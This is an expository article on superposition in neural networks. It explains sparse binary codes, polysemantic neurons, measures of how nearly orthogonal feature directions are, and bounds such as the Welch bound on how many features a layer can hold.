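# Sparse binary codes and feature orthogonality in neural networks

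## How can a layer stand for more concepts than it has neurons?

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. A layer with 50 neurons outputs 50 numbers. If each neuron stood for one concept, the layer could represent only 50 concepts, but trained networks appear to go well past that limit. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) cites ample evidence that neural networks linearly represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

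Superposition is possible because a concept can be a pattern over several neurons, and patterns can share neurons. When several concepts are present, their patterns add up, and the sum can resemble the pattern for an absent concept. The risk of this error depends on how much the patterns overlap and how many concepts are present at once.

### Neurons, activations and features

In an artificial network, a neuron is one position in a layer's output, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. The activations of a whole layer form a vector. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) call the space of these vectors activation space in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. A layer of n neurons has an n-dimensional activation space, and the network maps each input to one point in it.

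A feature, or concept, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French". Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the term for a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this definition is slightly circular. They also consider counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". Another option is to count only properties that people understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network had found and no chemist had.

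The same paper describes features as directions in activation space. Each feature has a fixed vector, its feature direction, and adds that vector to the layer's activations in proportion to how strongly the feature is present. If m features have strengths x₁ to xₘ and directions w₁ to wₘ, the activations are

a = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ.

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had its own direction.

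A binary codeword is the simplest kind of feature direction. It has a 1 at each of the K neurons that stand for the concept and a 0 everywhere else. Real activations take many values, but binary codes are easy to count and have most of the same difficulties.

### Local, dense and sparse codes

The simplest code gives each concept its own neuron. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation and notes that it is easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors the structure of the knowledge it contains. Any set of concepts can be active at once without confusion, but n neurons can represent only n concepts. The biological version is the "grandmother cell", a single neuron for one's grandmother. Ivanitskiy and colleagues recall that the name began as a joke. The well-known neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston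 also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

At the other extreme, a dense code uses all 2ⁿ on-off patterns of n neurons, so about half the neurons are on for a typical concept. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) gives the ASCII code for text characters as an example. In ASCII, A is 1000001 and B is 1000010. Switching on the neurons for both gives 1000011, which is C, so a dense code can represent only one concept at a time. Most of its capacity is also useless in practice. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) estimates that a separate pattern for every moment of a lifetime would take only about 40 extra neurons.

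A sparse distributed code lies between the two. Each concept gets K of the n neurons, with K much smaller than n, and the number of possible codewords is n! / (K! (n − K)!). For n = 50 and K = 5 that is

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 2,118,760.

The table compares the three codes for a layer of 4 neurons and a layer of 50. Its last column follows Földiák.

| Code | Neurons on per concept | Codewords, n = 4 | Codewords, n = 50 | Concepts at once |
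|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 4 | 50 | any number |
| Sparse | K (2 of 4, or 5 of 50) | 6 | 2,118,760 | several |
| Dense | about half | 16 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | one |

The number of possible sparse codewords grows very fast with the size of the layer. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015) calculate in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* that 2,048 neurons with 40 on per codeword allow 2.37 × 10⁸⁴ codewords, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

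Few of these codewords can be used together. Many differ by a single neuron, and a readout (the procedure that recovers the concepts from the activations) has to tolerate some error so that one faulty neuron doesn't erase a concept. Ahmad and Hawkins therefore count two codewords as a match when they share at least θ neurons, where θ is a threshold below K. To count the codewords that share exactly b neurons with a given one, they multiply the number of ways to choose b of its K neurons by the number of ways to choose the other K − b from the n − K neurons outside it. For n = 50 and K = 5, each codeword shares four neurons with 225 others and three with 9,900. With θ = 3, each codeword matches 10,125 others, or about 1 in 209 of all codewords.

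The code must use a subset of codewords in which no two match. Under a strict rule that no two may share more than one neuron, at most 122 of the two million codewords can be used, because each uses up 10 of the layer's 1,225 pairs of neurons. Random matches are much rarer in larger layers. With 1,024 neurons, 4 on per codeword and a threshold of 2, Ahmad and Hawkins put the chance that a random codeword matches a given one at 1 in 14,587. With 20 on and a threshold of 10, the chance falls below 1 in 10¹³, although a match still requires only half of the codeword's neurons.

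### How two concepts produce a third

Distinct codewords are enough only when concepts appear one at a time. A layer of four neurons with two on per concept has six codewords, so it can represent more single concepts than it has neurons. Suppose "dog" is 1100, "car" is 0011 and "piano" is 1010. An input with a dog and a car gives the sum 1111. The readout for "piano" depends on neurons 1 and 3, which are both on, so it falsely detects a piano. Földiák calls such false concepts "ghost" items.

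If dog, car and piano are the only concepts in use, a better readout can still get this right, because no other combination of the three adds up to 1111 (dog and piano, for instance, give 2110). Once all six codewords are in use, no readout can, because the pairs 1100 and 0011, 1010 and 0101, and 1001 and 0110 all produce the same activations, 1111. A better readout can therefore correct simple interference, but it cannot recover information that the activations don't contain.

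Graded activations have the same problem. Ivanitskiy and colleagues place red, green and blue in a plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart, and let each colour's strength run from 0 to 1. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point. If all three colours are equally strong, they cancel to zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that no decoder can then distinguish the fully active pattern from an empty one. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours can be present at once, but then salmon and white cannot be represented.

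### Two meanings of "sparse"

Writers use "sparse" for two largely unrelated conditions. A code is sparse when the number of neurons each concept uses, K, is much smaller than the number of neurons in the layer, n. Activity is sparse when the number of concepts present on any one input, k, is much smaller than the total number of concepts, m.

Either condition can hold without the other. A local code has the smallest possible K and works even when every concept is present. In the colour example, green and blue each use both available dimensions, and the scheme works only because few colours may be on together. By "sparse features", Elhage and colleagues mean rare ones, such as people with a modest public presence, who probably appear in less than one in a million of the tokens (word fragments) that a language model processes. The direction for such a person may well spread over every neuron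 in the layer.

The number of neurons per concept and the number of concepts active at once are easy to confuse because both affect how many neurons are on. Foldiak and Endres describe a scene whose code is the sum of its objects' codes. Each object's code can be sparse while the scene's code is much denser. In the layer of 50 neurons with K = 5, one concept switches on 10% of the neurons, and six concepts with no neurons in common switch on 60%. An experimenter who measures only the fraction of active neurons cannot tell a few concepts with large codewords from many concepts with small ones.

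Superposition mostly relies on sparse activity. Ivanitskiy and colleagues order the quantities by size, with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. For example, a layer with 50 neurons and 1,000 features, at most 3 of them active at once, has 166,667,501 possible patterns of active features.

### Superposition and composition

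A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons or by building concepts out of parts. The traditional term "distributed representation" covers both methods, so *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, classes superposition as a subtype of it.

 *Scaling Monosemanticity* also ties the idea to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers sparse vectors from few measurements.

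In 1989 Thorpe described four codes for coloured shapes, ranging from local to distributed. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from Anthropic, reclassifies them. Suppose there are sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. Thorpe's local code needs sixteen neurons, one per object. His semi-local code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red square activates the "red" and "square" neurons. His highly distributed code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns, one for each object.

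Olah argues that Thorpe's semi-local and highly distributed codes save neurons in unrelated ways, although Thorpe's names suggest that the codes differ only in how distributed they are. The semi-local code uses composition: it builds objects from reusable parts, and no two parts share a neuron. The highly distributed code uses superposition: it represents sixteen unrelated items with four neurons, without dividing the items into parts. Thorpe's semi-distributed code combines composition and superposition. Colours share one group of neurons and shapes share another, so neurons A and B together mean green, while D and E together mean square.

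The codes differ in which sets of objects a neuron in the next layer can select by comparing a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The local code lets it select any set, such as black circles and white triangles without black triangles or white circles. The semi-local code does not allow that selection, because the two wanted objects together use the same four weights (black, white, circle and triangle) as the two unwanted ones. Both pairs therefore have the same total, so the wanted objects cannot both exceed the threshold while the unwanted ones both fall short. The semi-local code does let a neuron select everything red, including red shapes that never occurred in training, which the highly distributed code generally does not.

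When a layer represents two objects by combining neurons for color and shape, the active neurons don't show which color belongs to which shape. A red square next to a blue circle activates the same four neurons (red, blue, square and circle) as a blue square next to a red circle.

Two layers can be equally sparse but use different kinds of code. Földiák compares a sparse code that picks K neurons at random for each item with one in which every neuron stands for a meaningful property. The random code shows only whether an item is present, while the meaningful one also shows which items are alike and in what respect.

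Composition and superposition also trade off against each other, as Olah shows by counting activation patterns. A layer of n on-off neurons has 2ⁿ patterns. If m features can combine freely, they need 2ᵐ patterns, so m cannot exceed n. If they never combine, each needs only one pattern and the layer can represent up to 2ⁿ features, though only a nonlinear readout can retrieve them. If features combine only rarely, the unused patterns can represent more features. A layer of 50 neurons could represent at most about 47 million features if no more than two are active at once, about 189,000 if no more than three are, and 50 if any combination can occur. These are upper bounds from counting alone, and a practical readout will retrieve far fewer features.

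### Neurons that respond to several concepts

Superposition would explain why many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If a layer has more features than neurons, some of its neurons must respond to more than one feature. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of networks that process images and text together, found a neuron in the sixteenth layer of one model that is most active for squares, circles and the colour pink.

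The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations accounting for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2, or under 2%. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because a neuron without a short explanation may respond to several features or to one concept that people do not readily recognise. A comment on the essay gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and examines a direction that tracks entropy. Because the direction responds to both warmth and the mixing of gases, the researcher wrongly concludes that it is polysemantic.

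The essay's main point is that polysemantic neurons can arise without any superposition, and a rotation is the simplest case. Take two neurons and two features, with the first feature on neuron 1 and the second on neuron 2. Shi and colleagues rotate this arrangement by 45 degrees. The activations become

neuron 1 = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and neuron 2 = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but the layer has lost no information. Adding the two activations and dividing by √2 recovers x₁ exactly, whatever the value of x₂. Subtracting neuron 1's activation from neuron 2's and dividing by √2 recovers x₂ exactly. The layer still represents only two features in two dimensions, and their directions remain at right angles.

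Whether training discourages such rotations depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating a word embedding and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual axes of an embedding have no special meaning. Many other layers apply a function to each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This makes the axes special and makes features more likely to line up with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

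A count of polysemantic neurons cannot measure superposition, because rotating the axes changes the count but not the inner products between feature directions.

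## What does it mean for features to be orthogonal or nearly disjoint?

The inner product of two vectors multiplies their entries at each neuron and adds up the results. Two feature directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their inner product is zero. The simplest way to read a feature, the matched readout, takes the inner product of the activations with the feature's direction. Other active features add nothing to the result if their directions are orthogonal to that one.

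People often confuse orthogonality with two other ways features can be separate. Two codewords are disjoint when they share no neurons, and two concepts have disjoint activity when they never appear on the same input.

Disjoint codewords are always orthogonal, because at least one of the two entries at every neuron is zero, which makes every term of their inner product zero. The converse can fail when entries can be negative. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) share both neurons, but their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0. Without negative entries, the terms cannot cancel, so orthogonal and disjoint mean the same thing.

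Binary codewords are orthogonal only if they share no active neurons, which limits how many orthogonal codewords a layer can hold. If each codeword uses K of the layer's n neurons, at most n/K codewords can be mutually orthogonal. With 50 neurons and K = 5, the limit is 10, compared with 50 for a local code, which uses one neuron per feature. Allowing negative entries can raise the limit for larger K to as many as 50, but no higher, because an n-dimensional space holds at most n mutually orthogonal directions. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal.

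Disjoint activity is a property of the data and does not constrain the features' directions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features, including sets in which only one feature could be active at a time. The networks tended to give features in these sets opposite directions, which are as far from orthogonal as two directions can be. Features that always appeared together tended to get orthogonal directions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "incidental interference" for concepts that share dimensions because they rarely occur together, as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might. It uses "structural interference" for overlap that reflects a real relationship, such as the order of the days of the week.

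### The overlap of two binary codewords

The usual measure of how close two directions are to orthogonal is their cosine, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths. It runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for orthogonal ones to 1 for identical ones. A binary codeword with K ones has length √K, and the inner product of two codewords is the number of neurons they share, b. Hence

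cosine = b / (√K × √K) = b / K.

If each binary codeword has K = 5 active neurons, two codewords that share one neuron have a cosine of 0.2. Limiting every pair to at most one shared neuron is therefore the same as limiting their cosine to at most 0.2, so "nearly disjoint" and "nearly orthogonal" mean the same thing for binary codewords.

Two random codewords share K²/n neurons on average, because each of the K neurons in the first belongs to the second with probability K/n. Their average cosine is K/n, so for n = 50 and K = 5, the average overlap is half a neuron and the average cosine is 0.1.

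The average overlap of K²/n is a problem because overlaps between binary codewords are never negative, so they cannot cancel when several concepts are active. Each extra active concept adds K²/n, on average, to the matched readout of every other concept.

### Cancelling the average with negative entries

A small negative value on the unused neurons removes this average. Suppose each codeword has a 1 at its K neurons and −c, instead of 0, at the other n − K. Its entries add up to

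s = K − c(n − K).

If the K neurons are chosen at random, the average entry at any one neuron is s/n. Two independently placed codewords then have an average product of (s/n)² at each neuron, and over n neurons the expected inner product is

n × (s/n)² = s²/n.

With c = 0 this is K²/n again. It is zero when the entries sum to zero, which happens at c = K/(n − K), or only 1/9 for n = 50 and K = 5. The table shows how the cosine of a codeword with all the others changes.

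| Neurons shared | Proportion of codewords | Cosine with 0 on unused neurons | Cosine with −1/9 on unused neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | 0 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 35.2% | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.78 |

The negative entries shift the cosines and slightly widen their spread, raising the standard deviation from 0.129 to 0.143. The new value is 1/√(n − 1) for any K, almost the same as the 1/√n for random directions. Individual pairs still interfere, but positive and negative interference now balance on average.

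A neuron followed by ReLU cannot output a negative number, so the negative values have to be in the readout, as negative weights on the neurons that a concept does not use. The probe vector therefore differs from the feature direction.

Negative entries also allow features to be disjoint without being orthogonal, and vice versa. In a layer of four neurons with K = 2, c = 1 makes the average entry zero. "Dog" then changes from 1100 to (1, 1, −1, −1), and "car" changes from 0011 to (−1, −1, 1, 1). Their positive entries are on different neurons, but the two vectors are exact opposites rather than orthogonal. "Piano" changes from 1010 to (1, −1, 1, −1), which is orthogonal to "dog" even though they share one positive neuron.

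### Measuring a whole set of codewords

A layer has many pairs of features, so researchers need ways to describe all the pairs together. The six possible codewords of the four-neuron layer are a convenient test case: dog (1100), car (0011), piano (1010), tree (0101), boat (1001) and lamp (0110).

The Gram matrix is the table of all inner products. For binary codewords it lists the overlaps, with K on the diagonal.

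| | dog | car | piano | tree | boat | lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| car | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| piano | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| tree | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| boat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Dividing every entry by K = 2 gives the cosines, so each concept has a cosine of 0.5 with four others and 0 with the fifth. The Gram matrix determines the arrangement of directions up to a rotation or reflection. But it can be very large, since 16,384 features have more than 134 million pairs. Patterns in it are also easy to miss because, as Ivanov and colleagues point out, listing the features in a different order scatters any blocks of related ones.

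**Coherence** reduces the table to one number, the largest absolute cosine between two different features:

μ = max |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|, over all pairs i ≠ j.

Here the coherence μ is 0.5. The Welch bound is a lower limit on the coherence of m directions in n dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that if all directions have length 1 and at most k features are active, each with a strength between −1 and 1, the interference in a matched readout cannot exceed kμ. "Dog" and "car" together reach this limit, because they raise the reading for "piano" by 2 × 0.5 = 1, as much as the "piano" feature would at full strength.

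Coherence doesn't measure how many pairs overlap. The set of dog, car and piano has the same coherence as the full set of six, although only the smaller set keeps every combination of concepts distinct. Coherence also doesn't depend on the sign of an overlap. If unused neurons are set to −1 instead of 0, coherence rises to 1, the worst possible value, because "dog" and "car" become opposites. But a dog on its own then produces readings of zero for four of the other concepts and a negative reading for "car", which a ReLU would remove. In the original code, those four readings are at half strength.

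**Mean maximum absolute cosine** is less sensitive to a single bad pair. For each feature it takes the largest absolute cosine with any other feature, and then averages over the m features:

ρ = (1/m) Σᵢ max |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|, with the maximum over all j ≠ i.

The six codewords have ρ = 0.5, the same as their coherence. Suppose the layer gains two neurons and a seventh concept, "moon", that uses only those two. Coherence stays at 0.5, but ρ falls to 3/7, or about 0.43.

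*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses this measure to set the difficulty of a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The benchmark has 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, and its ρ is about 0.15 even after a procedure that pushes the directions apart. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. ρ is about four times larger because it uses each feature's largest overlap with any of the other 16,383. It therefore leaves out the feature's smaller overlaps, which can add up.

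**Feature dimensionality** does count every neighbour. Elhage and colleagues introduced it as the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, study the same quantity under the name capacity. It is

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where |wᵢ| is the length of the direction and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature that is orthogonal to all others has D = 1, and overlap lowers the value towards 0. For "dog", the top is 2² = 4 and the bottom is 2² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 0² = 8, so D = 1/2.

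Scherlis and colleagues also interpret Dᵢ as the squared correlation between a feature's strength and its matched readout, which holds if the features' strengths are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Dᵢ is 1/2 for "dog", so half of the variation in its readout comes from dogs and the other half from pianos, trees, boats and lamps.

This explains why the dimensionalities of all features can never add up to more than n. Under the same assumptions, the best linear readouts of n activations can explain at most n features' worth of variation in total, and matched readouts can do no better. Adding features beyond n only divides the same total among more features.

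The next table collects the results for the example.

| Codewords | Coherence | Mean maximum absolute cosine | Dimensionality of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, car and piano | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8 and 0.67 | 2.27 |
| All six | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| All six, plus moon on two extra neurons | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.5 (moon: 1) | 4 |
| All six, with −1 on unused neurons | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

Unlike coherence, dimensionality distinguishes the first two sets. But it gives "dog" the same value of 1/2 in the second and fourth rows, even though "dog" has a cosine of 0.5 with each of four concepts in one and a single exact opposite in the other. Scherlis and colleagues note that, in general, a list of capacities does not determine the directions.

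The six original codewords also fall short of the limit, with a sum of 3 in a layer of 4 neurons. Ivanov and colleagues detect an uneven spread of features with the frame operator, an n-by-n matrix that gives the total squared length of all the features along any direction. For the six codewords, this total is 6 along the direction in which all four neurons are equally active, and only 2 along each direction perpendicular to it. The total is larger along the first direction because the codewords have no negative entries. If the unused neurons are set to −1 instead of 0, the codewords have no length along that direction and spread evenly over the remaining three dimensions, so their sum of 3 is the most that three dimensions allow.

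### Overlap between concepts that never meet

All the measures so far depend only on the directions. They give an overlap its full weight even if the two concepts never appear together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure called effective interference that also takes the data into account. For two features whose directions have length 1, it is

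Iᵢⱼ = cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) × pᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the fraction of inputs on which both features are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs.

"Dog" and "piano" have a cosine of 0.5. If they appear together on 1% of inputs, both with strength 1, their effective interference is 0.5 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.005. If they never appear together, their effective interference is zero, however large the cosine. Costa and Tolooshams call this unrealized overlap.

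A pair of features that are active together on 10% of inputs, with an average product of 0.1, also scores 0.005. Frequent weak interactions and rare strong ones can therefore get the same score, so the paper also reports the three factors separately. The difference could matter in practice because a readout with a threshold can ignore any number of weak disturbances but may fail on a single strong one.

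If strengths are never negative, the sign of the measure is the sign of the cosine. Costa and Tolooshams call the interference constructive when two active features point in similar directions, which makes their sum longer than it would be if they were orthogonal. They call it destructive when the features point in opposing directions, which makes the sum shorter. These terms describe the length of the sum, not whether the effect is good or bad for the network.

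Errors can occur even when effective interference is zero. Suppose dogs and cars appear together, but pianos never appear with either. "Dog" and "car" have a cosine of 0, and the two pairs that include "piano" have p = 0, so the effective interference is zero for all three pairs. But a dog and a car together still produce a ghost piano. The formula multiplies the strengths of two features that are both present, so it leaves out errors about absent features, such as this ghost.

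The result depends on where the strengths come from. The true strengths in a trained network are unknown, so Costa and Tolooshams use the ones that a sparse autoencoder infers from the activations. If the autoencoder marked the ghost piano as active, "piano" and "dog" would count as present together and the effective interference would no longer be zero, but we still couldn't tell from it that the piano was false.

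### Which inner product?

Every cosine above uses the ordinary inner product, which counts all neurons equally. Rotating the activation space preserves this product, but stretching or slanting the space changes it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that the choice of inner product is ambiguous in the last step of a language model.

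In that step, the model has turned the text so far into a vector λ, and it has a fixed vector γ for each word in its vocabulary. The probability that a word comes next is proportional to exp(λ · γ). Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and λ by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves every product λ · γ and every probability unchanged, but it can change the angles between word vectors. For example, if A turns (x, y) into (x + y, y), the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value for both sets of vectors.

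A layer with ReLU allows less freedom, because mixing its neurons would generally change what ReLU does. One can still double a neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output. This rescaling can change the cosine between two codewords but not which neurons each one uses, so disjoint codewords stay disjoint, while orthogonal vectors with negative entries may stop being orthogonal.

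Training does not determine the inner product, so Park and colleagues choose one based on the meaning of the concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable because all four combinations are possible ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). English-to-French and English-to-Russian changes are not separable, because a word cannot undergo both. A causal inner product is one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

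To find one, they assume that the language of a word picked at random from the vocabulary reveals nothing about its gender, and likewise for other separable concepts. This narrows the options without leaving a single answer, and they take the simplest:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how widely they spread in each direction. Using this formula is equivalent to stretching the space until the word vectors spread equally in all directions, a step known as whitening, and then taking the ordinary inner product.

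Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions were mainly groups of related concepts, such as verb forms and pairs of languages. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the same approach to the differences between languages within a model.

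Near-orthogonality between two feature directions is weak evidence that a model has learned to keep the two concepts apart. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, argues that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. In Gemma-2B, the whitened directions for joy and sadness were about as orthogonal as those in a hierarchy of animals, although one might expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Categories filled with random objects gave the same result, as did untrained word vectors. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 1/√2048, or 0.022.

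The larger cosines between related concepts are harder to dismiss as an effect of dimension, but some may have a trivial cause. The changes from "run" to "runs" and from "run" to "running" start at the same word, so their directions would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the three word vectors were equally long and mutually orthogonal.

Park and colleagues also added a gender direction to λ, which made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but left the odds of "King" against "king" about the same. The second result is not independent evidence of separation, because the change in the log-odds is proportional to the causal inner product between the gender direction and the difference between "King" and "king", and whitening would make that product small for most unrelated words. Better evidence comes from word pairs that the researchers did not use to estimate a direction. For 26 of the 27 concepts,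 the differences within these pairs aligned with the direction much more closely than differences between random words did. This supports the claim that concepts have consistent directions, but it does not show that training made those directions orthogonal.

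## How many nearly orthogonal codewords fit in a layer?

When a layer has more features than neurons, the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal. The coherence of a set of directions is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. One can fix the number of features m and look for the lowest possible coherence, or fix a tolerance ε and count how many directions fit with coherence at most ε.

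### The Welch bound

For m directions in n dimensions, with m larger than n, the coherence μ satisfies

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

Welch published this bound in 1974 and, according to *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009), applied it to signal design for multichannel communications. Several mathematicians proved it independently, and *Game of Sloanes* (2019) lists five names for it.

The proof uses only the rank and the diagonal of the Gram matrix, the table of inner products. With every direction scaled to length 1, the diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to m. Because the directions lie in n dimensions, the matrix has rank at most n, so at most n eigenvalues are nonzero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, n numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. Here each would be m/n, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least n × (m/n)²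 = m²/n.

The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal contributes m, which leaves at least

m²/n − m = m(m − n)/n

for the squared cosines off the diagonal. There are m(m − 1) of them, so their average is at least (m − n)/(n(m − 1)). The largest is at least as big as the average, and taking the square root gives the bound.

For n = 50 and m = 100, the bound is √(50/(50 × 99)) = √(1/99), or about 0.10. However a network arranges 100 features on 50 neurons, at least one pair has an absolute cosine of 0.10 or more. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) proves a version of the bound for dot products between the features and a separate set of probe vectors. If every probe has a dot product of 1 with its own feature, some probe must still have a dot product of at least 0.10 in absolute value with another feature.

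The bound grows very little as features are added. For n = 50, it approaches 1/√50, or 0.141, as m increases, which is only the typical cosine of two random directions. Welch therefore derived a family of bounds by applying the same argument to powers of the cosines. Raising every entry of the Gram matrix to the power t keeps the diagonal at 1 and shrinks the other entries. The rank can increase, but only up to the binomial coefficient C(n + t − 1, t), the number of ways to choose t items from n kinds with repeats. For a million directions in 50 dimensions, the original bound gives 0.141 and the version with t = 4 gives 0.199.

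### Directions that attain the bound

A set of directions attains the Welch bound only if both inequalities in the proof are equalities. The nonzero eigenvalues must all be equal, which means that the features have the same total squared length along every direction of the space. Such a set is called a tight frame. All the absolute cosines must also be equal, which makes the set equiangular. A set with both properties is an equiangular tight frame.

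The three colour directions at 120 degrees are an example, because their cosines are all −1/2 and the Welch bound for n = 2 and m = 3 is 1/2. In three dimensions, the six lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron have absolute cosines of 1/√5, or 0.447, which also equals the bound. Five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon form a tight frame but not an equiangular one. Shi and colleagues calculate that the squared cosines of these five directions add up to 7.5, the smallest possible total. But their coherence is 0.81, above the bound of 0.61, because some pairs are much closer than others.

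Equiangular tight frames exist only for some sizes. In n real dimensions, the number of directions m can be at most n(n + 1)/2, known as Gerzon's limit, which is 1,275 for n = 50. *Game of Sloanes* adds that, unless m = n + 1, m must also be within Gerzon's limit for m − n dimensions. This rules out five directions in three dimensions, for example, because the limit for two dimensions is 3. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that a frame exists. *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019) describes the existence of frames with complex entries as an open question, and *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (2015) collects the known cases. Most of those come from combinatorial designs, so there is no general method for constructing a frame for a layer of a given size.

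### Exponentially many directions at a fixed tolerance

If small cosines are acceptable, random directions are enough to fit a very large number of features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove this with a standard argument. Each direction gets n entries of +1/√n or −1/√n, with signs from coin flips. The cosine of two such directions is the average of n random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its expected value, gives

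probability that |cosine| exceeds ε ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2).

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair fails is no larger than the sum of the probabilities for all pairs, a step known as the union bound. That sum is at most

m(m − 1) exp(−nε²/2),

which is below 1 when m = exp(nε²/4). Some outcome of the coin flips must then have no failing pair, so a set of about exp(nε²/4) directions with every absolute cosine at or below ε exists.

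The table gives exp(nε²/4) for layers of three sizes.

| Neurons | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 768 | 6.8 | 2,165 | 3.2 × 10⁷ |
| 4,096 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁴⁰ |

The exponential helps only when nε² is large. For 50 neurons, the formula guarantees fewer directions than the 50 orthogonal ones the layer already has. Even for 4,096 neurons, it guarantees more than 4,096 directions only when ε exceeds about 0.09. At that size, doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the guaranteed number by more than 10¹³.

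These numbers are lower bounds on how many directions fit. With 4,096 neurons and ε = 0.1, one can draw about 392 million random directions instead of 28,000 and delete one direction from every pair that is not nearly orthogonal. The expected number of such pairs is less than half the number of directions drawn, so at least 196 million directions remain on average.

Writers on superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the same conclusion. According to the lemma, any m points can move into a space of roughly (ln m)/ε² dimensions, up to a constant factor, while every squared distance changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. To get nearly orthogonal directions from it, start with m orthogonal vectors of length 1, together with the origin. The inner product of two vectors depends only on lengths and distances:

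u · v = (|u|² + |v|² − |u − v|²) / 2.

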